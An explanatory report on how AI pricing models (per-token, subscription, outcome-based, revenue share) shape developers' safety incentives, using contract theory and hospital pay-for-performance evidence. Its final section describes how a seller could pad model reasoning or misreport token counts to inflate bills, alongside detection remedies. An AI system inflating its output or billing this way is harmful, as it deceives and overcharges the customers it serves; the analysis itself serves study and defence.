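# How AI pricing by tokens, subscriptions, outcomes or revenue share changes developers' safety incentives

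## How AI developers are paid and which safety decisions payment can affect

Most companies that train AI models charge for the amount of text a model processes, a monthly fee, or both. A few sellers charge only when the AI finishes a job, and OpenAI has proposed taking royalties on what customers make with its models. Pricing matters for safety because caution costs money. When a model declines a request or stops to ask a person for permission, or when the company behind it closes a suspicious account, someone loses a sale or some time. The form of payment largely determines who bears that loss.

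In this report, a model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and writes text in reply. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often part of a word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates in *Pricing* that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or searching the web. It continues step by step until the job is finished or something stops it. Each step is another call to the model, and whatever a tool sends back (a web page, an error message, a screenshot) is added to the model's input as more tokens. An agent can therefore use far more tokens in an afternoon than a person chatting with a model.

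The developer, which trains the model and sells access to it, often reaches the person who uses it through another firm. For example, if a furniture shop builds a support assistant on the model and puts it on its website, the shop is a customer firm and the shopper who types a complaint is the end user. A cloud company may also resell the model. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese financial news article by 华尔街见闻 on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Third parties have signed no contract with any of these firms but can still be harmed, such as a neighbour whose address the assistant gives to a stranger. The developer's contract is with the shop or the cloud company, so the neighbour's loss affects the developer's finances only indirectly, for example through a lawsuit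 or a customer who leaves.

### The four payment forms

Per-token pricing is a charge for each token read or written, whatever the result. A subscription is a fixed periodic fee for access, usually with a usage quota. Outcome-based pricing is a charge made only when the AI achieves a defined result, such as resolving a support case. A revenue share is a payment proportional to what the customer earns, and includes royalties, sales commissions and equity-style stakes. Each form has a different billing event, which is the recorded fact that makes a payment due. These events are, respectively, metered token use, a billing date, a result such as a case marked as resolved, and a sale in the customer's books.

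Under every form of pricing, the developer pays for the computing power each request uses. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion running its models while GPT-5 was its main model, four times its estimate for the staff involved. The forms differ in whether a request brings in any revenue to cover that cost.

| Payment form | One more request | One longer answer | One failed task |
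|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing | Revenue and cost both rise | Revenue and cost both rise | The customer pays anyway, and pays again to retry |
| Subscription | Cost rises; revenue does not, within the quota | Cost rises; revenue does not, within the quota | The fee stays the same; the developer bears the cost of a retry and may lose the subscriber |
| Outcome-based pricing | Cost rises; revenue follows only if the request leads to the result | Cost rises; revenue does not | No revenue; the developer bears the cost |
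| Revenue share | Cost rises; revenue follows only if the customer earns more | Cost rises; revenue follows only if the extra length helps the customer earn | The developer bears the cost and loses its share of what success would have earned |

In an example from Anthropic, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 in a one-hour coding session. The customer pays 25 cents for the reading, 37.5 cents for the writing and an hourly hosting fee of 8 cents, for a total of 70.5 cents. If the agent had written twice as much in the same hour, the bill would have been $1.08. If it had failed and the customer had rerun the whole session, the two runs would have cost $1.41. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee would have paid nothing extra in either case. A customer who paid only for completed work would have paid nothing for the failed run, and the developer would have covered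 the computing cost.

The table leaves out profit margins, which can change a developer's incentives. A developer paid by the token benefits from a longer answer only if the extra tokens sell for more than they cost to produce and the machines would otherwise have been idle. Recently, they have not been idle. Anthropic's prospectus, as 华尔街见闻 reports, says its customers want more computing power than it has. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, called computing power "the scarcest resource in AI". When capacity is full, a padded answer to one customer displaces a request from another who would also have paid, so the incentive to give longer answers is weaker than the table suggests. Full capacity also makes a heavy user on a flat fee more expensive, because the developer pays for the electricity and loses the revenue from selling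 that capacity by the token.

### How common each form is

Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, counted the forms of payment listed on public pricing pages on September 16 and 17, 2026. The dataset has 75 rows, roughly one per product line. Fifty-two rows cover companies in the Forbes AI 50, a ranking of prominent AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have two rows each, one for their consumer app and one for their API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Another 14 rows cover cloud platforms that sell AI, and Gupta chose the remaining nine for their unusual pricing.

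Of the 52 rows from AI companies, 23 had no public price. Of the other 29, 16 (55%) were subscriptions with a usage quota, and seven charged only for metered use. Two, the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, sold prepaid credit, which here amounts to per-token pricing paid in advance. Two more sold seats with metered usage on top, one sold flat seats, and one charged by outcome. By contrast, 12 of the 14 cloud platforms charged for consumption in some unit.

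Sierra was the only outcome-priced product among the AI companies, and it publishes its pricing model but not its rates. Gupta's hand-picked group added Intercom's Fin, Salesforce's Agentforce and Zendesk's AI agents. All four are sold for customer service. According to Gupta, this is because both sides can observe and audit a resolved case, so a contract can tie payment to it. Even these products do not always charge purely for outcomes. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution but sets a minimum of 50 resolutions a month, so part of the bill is effectively a fixed fee. Agentforce charges per conversation, even if the problem is not solved, which is close to ordinary metering. The sellers are also customer-service software companies. If such a company pays for tokens by usage but charges its customers per case, as it may, then it rather than the model's developer bears the risk of failure.

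Gupta acknowledges several limits to these counts. Pricing pages are marketing, and they don't show the terms that large customers negotiate. Twelve of the 23 companies without published prices direct visitors to a demonstration or a sales team, and outsiders don't know what those contracts look like or whether leaving them out raises or lowers the 55% figure. Several products also combine pricing forms in ways that make classifying them a judgment call. A second coder, working blind on a fifth of the rows, agreed with Gupta on the pricing category in 8 of 11 cases. The share of quota subscriptions ranges from 45% to 61% depending on how borderline products are classified, and from 41% to 65% if the method of counting product lines also varies. The sample leans towards English-language companies that were already prominent in 2026. Gupta works for the payments company Stripe, left it out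 of the sample, and had not yet released the dataset. Quota subscriptions still ranked first under every coding Gupta tried.

Other counts put outcome pricing somewhat higher. Gupta cites an analysis of about 200 business-software firms by the consultancy Bain, which found that roughly a tenth of the pricing meters measured outcomes. Gupta also cites a survey of 148 startup founders, 24% of whom mentioned outcome pricing. The survey figure is probably less reliable, because the founders were describing their own young companies and could name more than one form of pricing. Gupta's categories do not include revenue shares. Firms negotiate these deals privately, so public price lists are unlikely to show them.

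### Current prices and where the revenue comes from

Developers quote token prices per million tokens, with one rate for what the model reads and another for what it writes. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, costs $8 for tokens read and $40 for tokens written, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, Sonnet 5.5 $2 and $10, and Haiku 4.5 $1 and $5. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and the small GPT-6 Luna at 10 and 50 cents, so Astra's tokens cost a hundred times as much as Luna's. For each of these models, a written token costs five times as much as a read one, so the length of the answer strongly affects the bill.

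These are list prices. Anthropic halves them for work that can wait and negotiates discounts with its largest users. The prices also keep falling. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the private-market research firm Sacra.

Individual Claude subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on how much use they include. Business pricing can combine subscriptions with token charges, so one customer can put both kinds of pressure on a developer. A company that signs up on its own for Claude's Enterprise plan pays from $20 per seat each month, plus the ordinary token rates for usage. OpenAI also publishes token rates for use inside ChatGPT, which most people know as a subscription product.

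Revenue is a better guide than a count of products to which form of payment matters most to a developer, because a count gives a small image generator the same weight as the Claude API. Anthropic's revenue data is unusually good because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2025, metered use brought in $3.8 billion and subscriptions $0.8 billion, a split of 83% to 17%, according to 华尔街见闻, which cites the notes to Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company amended its prospectus on November 2, 2026 to include the third quarter, when revenue was just under $17 billion. For the first nine months of 2026, Sacra gives $26.3 billion from metered use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, or 79% to 21%. Subtracting the first half from those totals puts subscriptions at about 22% of third-quarter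 revenue.

So the subscription share has risen slightly, although an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions as usage shifts to agents. The rise may not come from consumers, because the subscription line includes Team and Enterprise plans as well as individual ones, and the prospectus does not separate them.

The same accounts give a rough idea of costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, against $5.6 billion of computing costs. Sacra puts computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter. These totals include more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so they don't show what Anthropic earns on one extra token, which would be the most useful figure.

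OpenAI's revenue leans the other way, toward subscriptions, though the evidence is weaker. Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy* estimates that ChatGPT brought in about 73% of the company's revenue in 2025 and the API 27%. In 2025, The Information projected 2026 revenue of about $20 billion from ChatGPT and $5 billion from the API, according to Thrad, a vendor's blog. OpenAI has since outgrown that total. Sacra's *OpenAI* reports revenue of $12.4 billion for the first half of 2026 and an annual rate of $40 billion by July. It is hard to say whether the four-to-one split survived that growth. ChatGPT revenue also includes advertising and some metered business use, so the 73% estimate is an upper limit on the subscription share. Sacra also finds that enterprise customers now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, but this doesn't show how much comes from subscriptions,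 since a business can pay by the seat or by the token.

Executives at OpenAI expect more payment by result. Friar named licensing, agreements based on intellectual property, and outcome-based pricing as the next stage. In July 2026 the company's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate buyers would turn towards outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). References to outcomes do not always mean outcome-based pricing, though. Friar also wrote that spending on OpenAI's API "grows in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but the API's price list is per token, so customers pay whether or not the tokens deliver anything.

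### The four safety decisions

Payment can affect many of a developer's decisions, four of which recur in contracts and product settings. Each of the four involves safety investment, which here means the money or computing power a developer spends, or the sales it forgoes, to lower the chance of harm.

One safety decision that payment can affect is how much autonomy to allow, meaning how much an agent does before a person reviews or approves it. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent finds 2,000 files that look obsolete. It can delete them and report afterwards, or it can stop and wait for approval. Waiting delays the worker. A developer paid by usage also loses a little revenue, because a waiting agent produces no tokens, and Anthropic's 8-cent hourly fee stops running while an agent waits for confirmation.

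Developers must also decide what the model should refuse. For example, nearly everyone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix wants to avoid an accident, but the answer also names the ingredients of a toxic gas. If the model or a filter attached to it declines, the refusal is usually a false positive, meaning a harmless request was treated as a harmful one. Instead of refusing outright, a developer can send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.2 for many of the queries that its cybersecurity and biology filters flag, passing them to a less capable Claude model so that the customer still gets some kind of answer.

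Developers need to monitor for misuse as well as refuse harmful requests, because some misuse can't be seen in any single request. A romance scammer might use one account to write three thousand affectionate messages to lonely strangers, each steering towards a request for money. Any one message can look harmless, so the developer can find the scam only by looking at many of them together. This takes computing power and usually requires storing data, which many business customers dislike. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, although eligible customers can still have zero data retention, an agreement that the developer stores none of their prompts or outputs. Enforcing usage rules also reduces sales. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its $33.2 billion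 revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, though breaking commercial terms isn't necessarily dangerous.

The developer also decides how much liability to accept, meaning how much of a loss it agrees to bear. If the furniture shop's assistant promises a customer a refund the shop does not owe, or an ordering agent buys 400 chairs when the manager wanted 40, the contract between the shop and the developer determines who pays. The contract may include a liability cap, which limits what one side can recover from the other. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

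### Why a pressure is not proof

The way a developer is paid makes some of these choices cost it more and others less. This puts pressure on the developer, but it may not yield. A company that earns more from longer answers may still keep them short because customers compare bills or its engineers dislike padding. Law, reputation and the founders' convictions also influence decisions, sometimes more than short-term revenue does.

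Anthropic's legal form gives it a duty to consider more than profit. As a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect the majority of its board. But the duty does not specify how much weight each consideration gets, and neither the charter nor the price list is enough to infer whether the company resists the incentives its pricing creates.

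A good test of whether payment changed a safety decision would compare how the same model responds to the same requests under two forms of payment. Such a comparison could use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells both by subscription and by the token. If the subscription version declined harmless questions noticeably more often, the flat fee might be the reason. The result wouldn't prove this, because the two groups of customers differ in other ways. For instance, business customers who use the API have to configure for themselves what happens to a flagged query.

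## What research on pay-for-performance predicts

In economists' models, higher pay for completed work reduces safety if safety competes with that work for time and money, and increases it if the two complement each other. Studies of hospitals have found both effects, and often no lasting effect.

### Effort that the buyer can't see

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost and cannot observe the care taken. Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The owner sees the breakdown but not the effort. A flat fee would give the repairman no financial reason to be thorough. Paying him for each day the machine runs would give him one, but even a well-repaired machine can break on the second day, and a repairman who dislikes risk will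 want extra money for taking that chance. The best contract balances the incentive against this risk. In Holmström's numerical version, the repairman puts in half the effort the owner could have required by watching, so the machine runs half as long on average.

The noisier the measure of output, the less a risk-averse worker's pay should depend on it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives a formula for a simple case in which pay is a fixed sum plus a share of measured output. The best share is 1/(1 + ρσ²c), where ρ is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and c is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. The worker should get half of each extra dollar of output if ρσ²c is 1, a fifth if it is 4, and all of it if the worker doesn't mind risk, because ρ is then 0.

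The 1979 paper also proved that the buyer can improve the contract with any further information about the worker's effort, however imprecise. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in the field. The principle implies that some information is useless. For example, good locks make a burglary less likely but may not affect how much a burglar takes. In that case a policyholder should pay a fixed deductible after any burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, because the insurer can't learn anything about the locks from the size of the loss.

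By the same reasoning, customers who can't see how carefully a developer tested a model should tie part of the payment to evidence of how well it was tested, such as incident records or outside audits. Token prices and monthly fees don't do this. Customers can learn almost nothing about the developer's care from a token count, which measures how much text the model processed.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

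Most workers have several tasks, and the buyer can measure some of them better than others. Strong pay for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one, which is known as the multitask problem. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the example of proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

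Holmström and Milgrom used the same idea to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and a date is easy to check. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If these qualities are essential and compete with speed for the builder's time, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This result also assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

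A small version of the model shows how the multitask problem could arise at an AI developer. Suppose the developer chooses how much effort, e1, to put into completed tasks and how much, e2, to put into safety. It earns b from customers for each unit of e1. It also earns r for each unit of e2 through its reputation, because customers avoid developers known for accidents. The two efforts together cost

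(e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the two efforts affect each other. If k is positive, more of one makes the other harder, which could happen if the same engineers do both. If k is negative, more of one makes the other easier.

The developer increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For tasks, this happens when e1 + k·e2 = b, and for safety when e2 + k·e1 = r. Solving the two equations gives

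e1 = (b − kr)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (r − kb)/(1 − k²)

The table sets r at 0.6 and varies the pay for completed tasks.

| Pay per unit of task effort (b) | Task effort if k = 0.5 | Safety effort if k = 0.5 | Safety effort if k = 0 | Safety effort if k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

If k is 0.5, raising the pay per task, b, from 0.6 to 1.0 cuts safety effort from 0.40 to 0.13, even though the reward for safety is unchanged, because the developer can earn more by moving its engineers to other work. Safety effort reaches zero at b = 1.2 and stays there at any higher rate. This threshold equals r/k, so a developer with twice as much reputation at stake (r) could earn twice as much per task before its safety effort fell to zero.

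These numbers are illustrative. Estimating k for a real developer requires knowing how much output it gives up for its safety work, which outsiders can't see.

Buyers can sometimes do better by paying less for the measured task. Suppose a unit of task effort is worth 1 to the customer, and a unit of safety effort is worth 0.4 to the customer on top of what the developer gains in reputation. With k at 0.5, Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives a best rate of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, at which safety effort is 0.27. If a unit of safety effort is worth another 0.4 to third parties, the best rate for everyone together falls to 0.6, which would raise safety effort to 0.40. But the customer and the developer have no financial reason to agree on 0.6, because together they would be worse off and third parties would get the benefit.

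### What can reverse the result

The last column of the table shows that higher pay for tasks increases safety when k is negative. A negative k is plausible for some kinds of safety work. For example, an agent that follows instructions more exactly will probably finish more tasks and delete fewer files that its user wanted to keep. Other safety work almost certainly competes with sales. Computers that scan old conversations for signs of fraud can't answer new requests at the same time.

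A customer could also pay for safety directly. In the example with k = 0.5, an extra payment of 0.2 per unit of safety effort would keep that effort at 0.40 when b rises from 0.6 to 1.0. But the customer has to measure safety somehow, and a developer paid according to that measure has a reason to raise its score even in ways that don't improve safety.

Reputation is the other main counterweight, and the example may understate it by holding the reward from reputation, r, fixed. A developer's main loss after an accident is future sales, which are worth more when each sale earns more. If r is always 0.6 times b, raising b from 0.6 to 1.0 increases safety effort from 0.08 to 0.13, even with k at 0.5. In general, higher pay per task increases safety if r rises by more than k for each one-unit increase in b. The effect of higher pay therefore depends heavily on whether customers hear about accidents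 and how many of them leave.

Holmström argues that concern for reputation can motivate people so strongly that bonuses become unnecessary. However, this concern can distort effort as a bonus can, because some kinds of performance are more visible than others. A developer may improve its reputation more by scoring well on a public safety test than by quietly stopping a fraud ring.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that measuring output more precisely can support informal judgments of quality rather than crowd them out. Better objective measures can make a continuing relationship more valuable, which gives the firm less reason to break its informal promises.

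Firms also protect unmeasured work with rules and job design. Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another worker with weak incentives. A developer could apply this by letting a safety team decide on releases and keeping that team's pay independent of sales. But the company's revenue would still depend on b, so its managers would have a reason to overrule the team or cut its budget.

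### Measures that count the wrong thing

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still be a bad basis for pay. George Baker analysed this problem in 1992, and Holmström's lecture gives a simple version. A buyer values only real work, but the measure is the sum of real work and manipulation. Suppose each costs the worker half the square of the effort put into it, and the worker receives a share α of measured output. The worker then supplies α of both. The real work is worth α and the total cost is α², so the net gain is α − α². This is one quarter when α is one half, and zero when the worker receives the full value of measured output, because the cost of manipulation then cancels the net gain from real work. A token meter could have the same flaw if it counted padding as accurately as useful text.

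Holmström's main example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling customers more products and checked their figures daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström judges the damage to its reputation far more costly. The bank had strong reasons to prevent this, but the managers who opened the accounts collected their bonuses long before the scandal. Concern for an AI developer's reputation may likewise have little effect on an employee whose job depends on this quarter's usage figures.

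He also thinks that pressure for measurable results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and a successful well is much easier to see than a slightly late repair to a backup system. The spill is closer to the safety problem in AI than the Wells Fargo case is, but the evidence is weaker because explanations of the spill differ widely.

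### Evidence from hospitals

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because they record deaths and because some health systems introduced performance pay in some hospitals but not others. In the largest American trial, the Premier programme, Medicare (the government insurer for older people) paid hospitals bonuses for quality. According to Cardiovascular Business, measured quality improved modestly over two years.

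Jha and colleagues found that the programme had no effect on 30-day mortality, even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where the bonuses explicitly depended on mortality, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012). They compared more than 6 million patients at the 252 participating hospitals and at hospitals outside the programme. Arnold Epstein, the senior author, pointed out that the incentives were small and that patient outcomes were not the programme's main focus.

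England's version, Advancing Quality, looked more successful at first. It began in October 2008 at all 24 eligible hospital trusts in the northwest. In the first year, the top quarter of hospitals earned an extra 4% on the relevant treatments and the next quarter earned an extra 2%. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) covers pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks over the first 18 months. It estimates that the programme reduced mortality by 1.3 percentage points, or 890 deaths (95% confidence interval 260 to 1,500).

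In *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014) followed the programme for 42 months and found that the advantage didn't last. Mortality kept falling at the participating hospitals but fell faster elsewhere, and by the end the remaining difference of 0.1 points could easily have been chance.

Some of the early gain may also reflect harm to other patients. The 1.3-point estimate compares the three paid conditions with the same conditions at other hospitals, and also with six conditions that earned no bonus. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports the two parts separately. Relative to the rest of England, mortality fell by 0.88 points for the paid conditions and rose by 0.39 points for the unpaid ones, a difference of roughly 1.3 points. The rise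 was not statistically significant, but if it was real, a little under a third of the estimated benefit was actually harm to patients whose treatment earned no bonus.

Britteon and colleagues then tested for the multitask problem more directly, which few studies have done. They linked patients with 50 emergency conditions that earned no bonus to the doctors who treated them. If the doctor treated no patients covered by the bonuses and had no exposure to the scheme through colleagues, mortality rose by 0.32 points relative to other regions. But mortality fell by 0.008 points for each additional bonus-eligible patient the doctor treated per quarter. Overall, mortality among patients with the 50 conditions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that hospitals moved resources away from these patients while individual doctors learned habits that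 helped everyone they treated. In terms of the worked example, k was positive for the hospital's budget and negative for the doctor's skills.

Many other programmes have had little effect in either direction. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examined three later American programmes, using data from 14 states, and found no consistent improvement. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* describes a British scheme that paid for treating high blood pressure. Researchers followed 400,000 patients over 84 months and found no detectable effect on the quality of their care. Treatment rates were already rising slightly when the payments began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the scheme look effective.

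### The dispute over readmission penalties

Since October 2012, Medicare has penalised American hospitals whose patients come back within 30 days more often than the national average. A hospital can avoid the penalty by treating patients better or by refusing to readmit them, which can be dangerous. Readmissions fell, but researchers still disagree about whether the penalties led to more deaths.

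*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9.2 million hospital stays between 2006 and 2014 and found no evidence that the programme increased deaths. The most worrying figures were for heart failure patients. Their risk-adjusted death rate in the month after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points per month before the programme was announced in 2010, and by 0.010 points per month between the announcement and the first penalties. But the rise had started as early as 2007, and its acceleration after the announcement was not statistically significant.

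That result does not establish that the programme was safe, because the confidence interval allows the rise to have sped up by as much as 0.015 points per month, which would add about 0.45 points over the 30 months before the penalties began. The study also found that a long decline in in-hospital deaths from both heart attacks and heart failure slowed significantly after the announcement. The decline resumed once the penalties were in force, so the penalties are not an obvious explanation for the slowdown.

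Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019), in *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, studied 3,263 hospitals and found that mortality increased among white patients with heart failure. A later paper on heart failure in Western Australia, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, describes the debate as continuing. Even with millions of patients and reliable death records, researchers have not settled whether a payment rule made care more dangerous.

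### Cheating and choosing easy cases

People under pressure to reach a target sometimes falsify the result. Holmström reports that investigators in Atlanta found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had earlier looked for cheating in Chicago by searching test data for classrooms with sudden score gains and suspicious answer patterns. According to Holmström, teaching to the test is a bigger concern in the debate about test-based pay than outright cheating, because it is legal, harder to detect and may harm students more.

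A seller can also improve its results by choosing easier customers. The Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme of the 1980s and 1990s, judged training centres partly by how many trainees found work. This gave centres a reason to enrol people who would have found jobs anyway and to avoid those who needed the most help, which could raise a centre's placement rate without improving its training.

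Public scorecards for heart surgery create a similar temptation to turn away risky patients. California began publishing results for bypass operations in 2003. By 2006 the death rate had fallen from 2.90% to 2.22%, and the number of operations had fallen by almost 27%, according to a study by Li and colleagues summarised in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. If the missing 27% were patients whom surgeons had turned away, and they would have had a death rate of about 4.7%, their absence would account for the whole improvement. That rate is plausible, since it is roughly twice the rate among patients who did have surgery in 2006. But surgeons may also have become better, and some of the missing patients may have received stents instead, so the totals don't prove that surgeons avoided risky cases.

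*The Impact of Pay-for-Performance on Quality of Care for Minority Patients* (2014) found no evidence that performance pay in the Premier programme harmed minority patients, whom one might expect hospitals to avoid under such a scheme.

### What carries over to AI developers

Like the teachers and builders in these models, AI developers sell something buyers can measure exactly, such as tokens, and provide something buyers mostly can't measure, such as scam prevention. The two also compete for resources, at least when computing power is short, as Anthropic says it is. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) apply the theory of moral hazard directly to AI pricing. They argue that token pricing can encourage wordiness and that subscriptions can encourage cheaper, lower-quality work. They also propose contracts that pay for measured quality, although measuring quality is noisy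 and costly.

Developers have much more revenue at stake than hospitals did. Advancing Quality put 2–4% of the revenue from the relevant treatments at risk, whereas metered use brings in about 79% of Anthropic's total revenue. The weak results from hospitals are therefore not good evidence that AI pricing has little effect. The hospital programmes also paid for quality, while most AI pricing pays for volume or access, so the closest parallel to AI safety is the treatment of patients for whom hospitals earned no bonus.

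Contract theory usually assumes that the buyer designs the payment to get good work out of the seller. In AI, the developer sets the pricing, and it may care more about covering its costs and attracting customers than about giving itself an incentive to do good work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few developers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will negotiate payment by outcome.

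The theoretical case for fixed pay may not apply to AI pricing either. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a builder does some careful work without a bonus. But a developer charging a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power used by every extra safety check, so a fixed fee could discourage checks as well as padding.

Risk probably matters less to a developer than to the repairman. A developer that completes millions of tasks can average out its luck, so it can accept strong incentives on ordinary work. This doesn't apply to rare disasters, where a single event could cost more than the developer can pay.

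Another difference is that a doctor can treat two patients differently, whereas a developer often sells the same trained model under several forms of payment. Training decisions should therefore respond to the developer's whole mix of revenue. The effect of any one form of payment is more likely to appear in usage limits, default settings and monitoring, which can differ between products.

Finding such an effect would require better records of harm. If one task in 100,000 causes serious harm, researchers would need about 4.7 million tasks under each form of payment to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved this rate. A large developer easily handles that many, but unlike a hospital, which knows which of its patients died, it usually can't tell which tasks caused serious harm.

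## Per-token pricing: paying for length, and trusting the meter

Under per-token pricing, a seller can raise its revenue by making a model write more, or by reporting more tokens than the model wrote. The seller may be the developer or another company that hosts or resells the model. Customers can discourage needless length by comparing what finished tasks cost them. Misreporting is harder to guard against because the seller counts the tokens.

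### What a seller gains from length

A seller can lengthen the visible answer or the reasoning that many models write before it, or let an agent take more steps. Extra steps are especially expensive because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at each one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 210,000 over 20. Sellers usually charge much less for rereading old text, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps.

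*Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models how much reasoning competing sellers would choose. In its example, two sellers charge 25% more than their costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The table shows what each option is worth.

| Option | Accuracy | Seller's cost | Price | Customer's net benefit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
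| Seller A, short reasoning | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| Seller A, long reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Seller B, short reasoning | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Seller B, long reasoning | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The customer buys from A either way, because even A's long reasoning is a better deal than anything B offers. A therefore chooses long reasoning and quadruples its profit. The customer loses 54 cents of benefit, so even after A's gain, the two together are 35 cents worse off.

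Competition limits this. If B could halve the cost of its short reasoning, it would offer the customer a net benefit of 69 cents, and A would have to return to short reasoning to keep the sale. In general, when customers always pick the best deal, the strongest seller uses as much reasoning as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. In simulations with small open models, Velasco and colleagues found markets up to 19% inefficient, comparing the total benefit under competition with the best achievable. That figure depends on the dollar values they assigned to accuracy.

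They propose replacing token charges with an auction in which sellers bid a quality and a price. The customer would pay the winner the value of its quality minus the net benefit of the second-best bid. In the example, A would win with short reasoning and the customer would pay 90 cents. This would remove the waste, but A would get the gains. Its profit would rise to 65 cents, while the customer's net benefit would fall from 55 cents to 50. The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is easier to get for arithmetic than for legal advice.

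Limited capacity and customers' spending limits also restrain sellers. But a spending limit only caps the loss, as *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, and does not show whether the seller lengthened the output.

### One text, many token counts

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller that misreports how many tokens a text contains without changing the text. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways because a model's vocabulary includes both long and short pieces. In the paper's example, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" spell the same word with four. The customer sees only the word and relies on the seller for the count, so the seller can double the charge at no extra cost to itself by reporting four tokens instead of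 two.

Competition on token prices could encourage this. A seller that advertises a price 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns the same per answer while looking cheaper. Customers can protect themselves by comparing total bills for the same work.

One remedy is to make sellers disclose the probability the model assigned to each token. Many sellers already use a setting called top-p, which restricts the model at each step to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p, such as 0.95. If the reported split contains a token outside that set, the customer knows the model did not produce that split.

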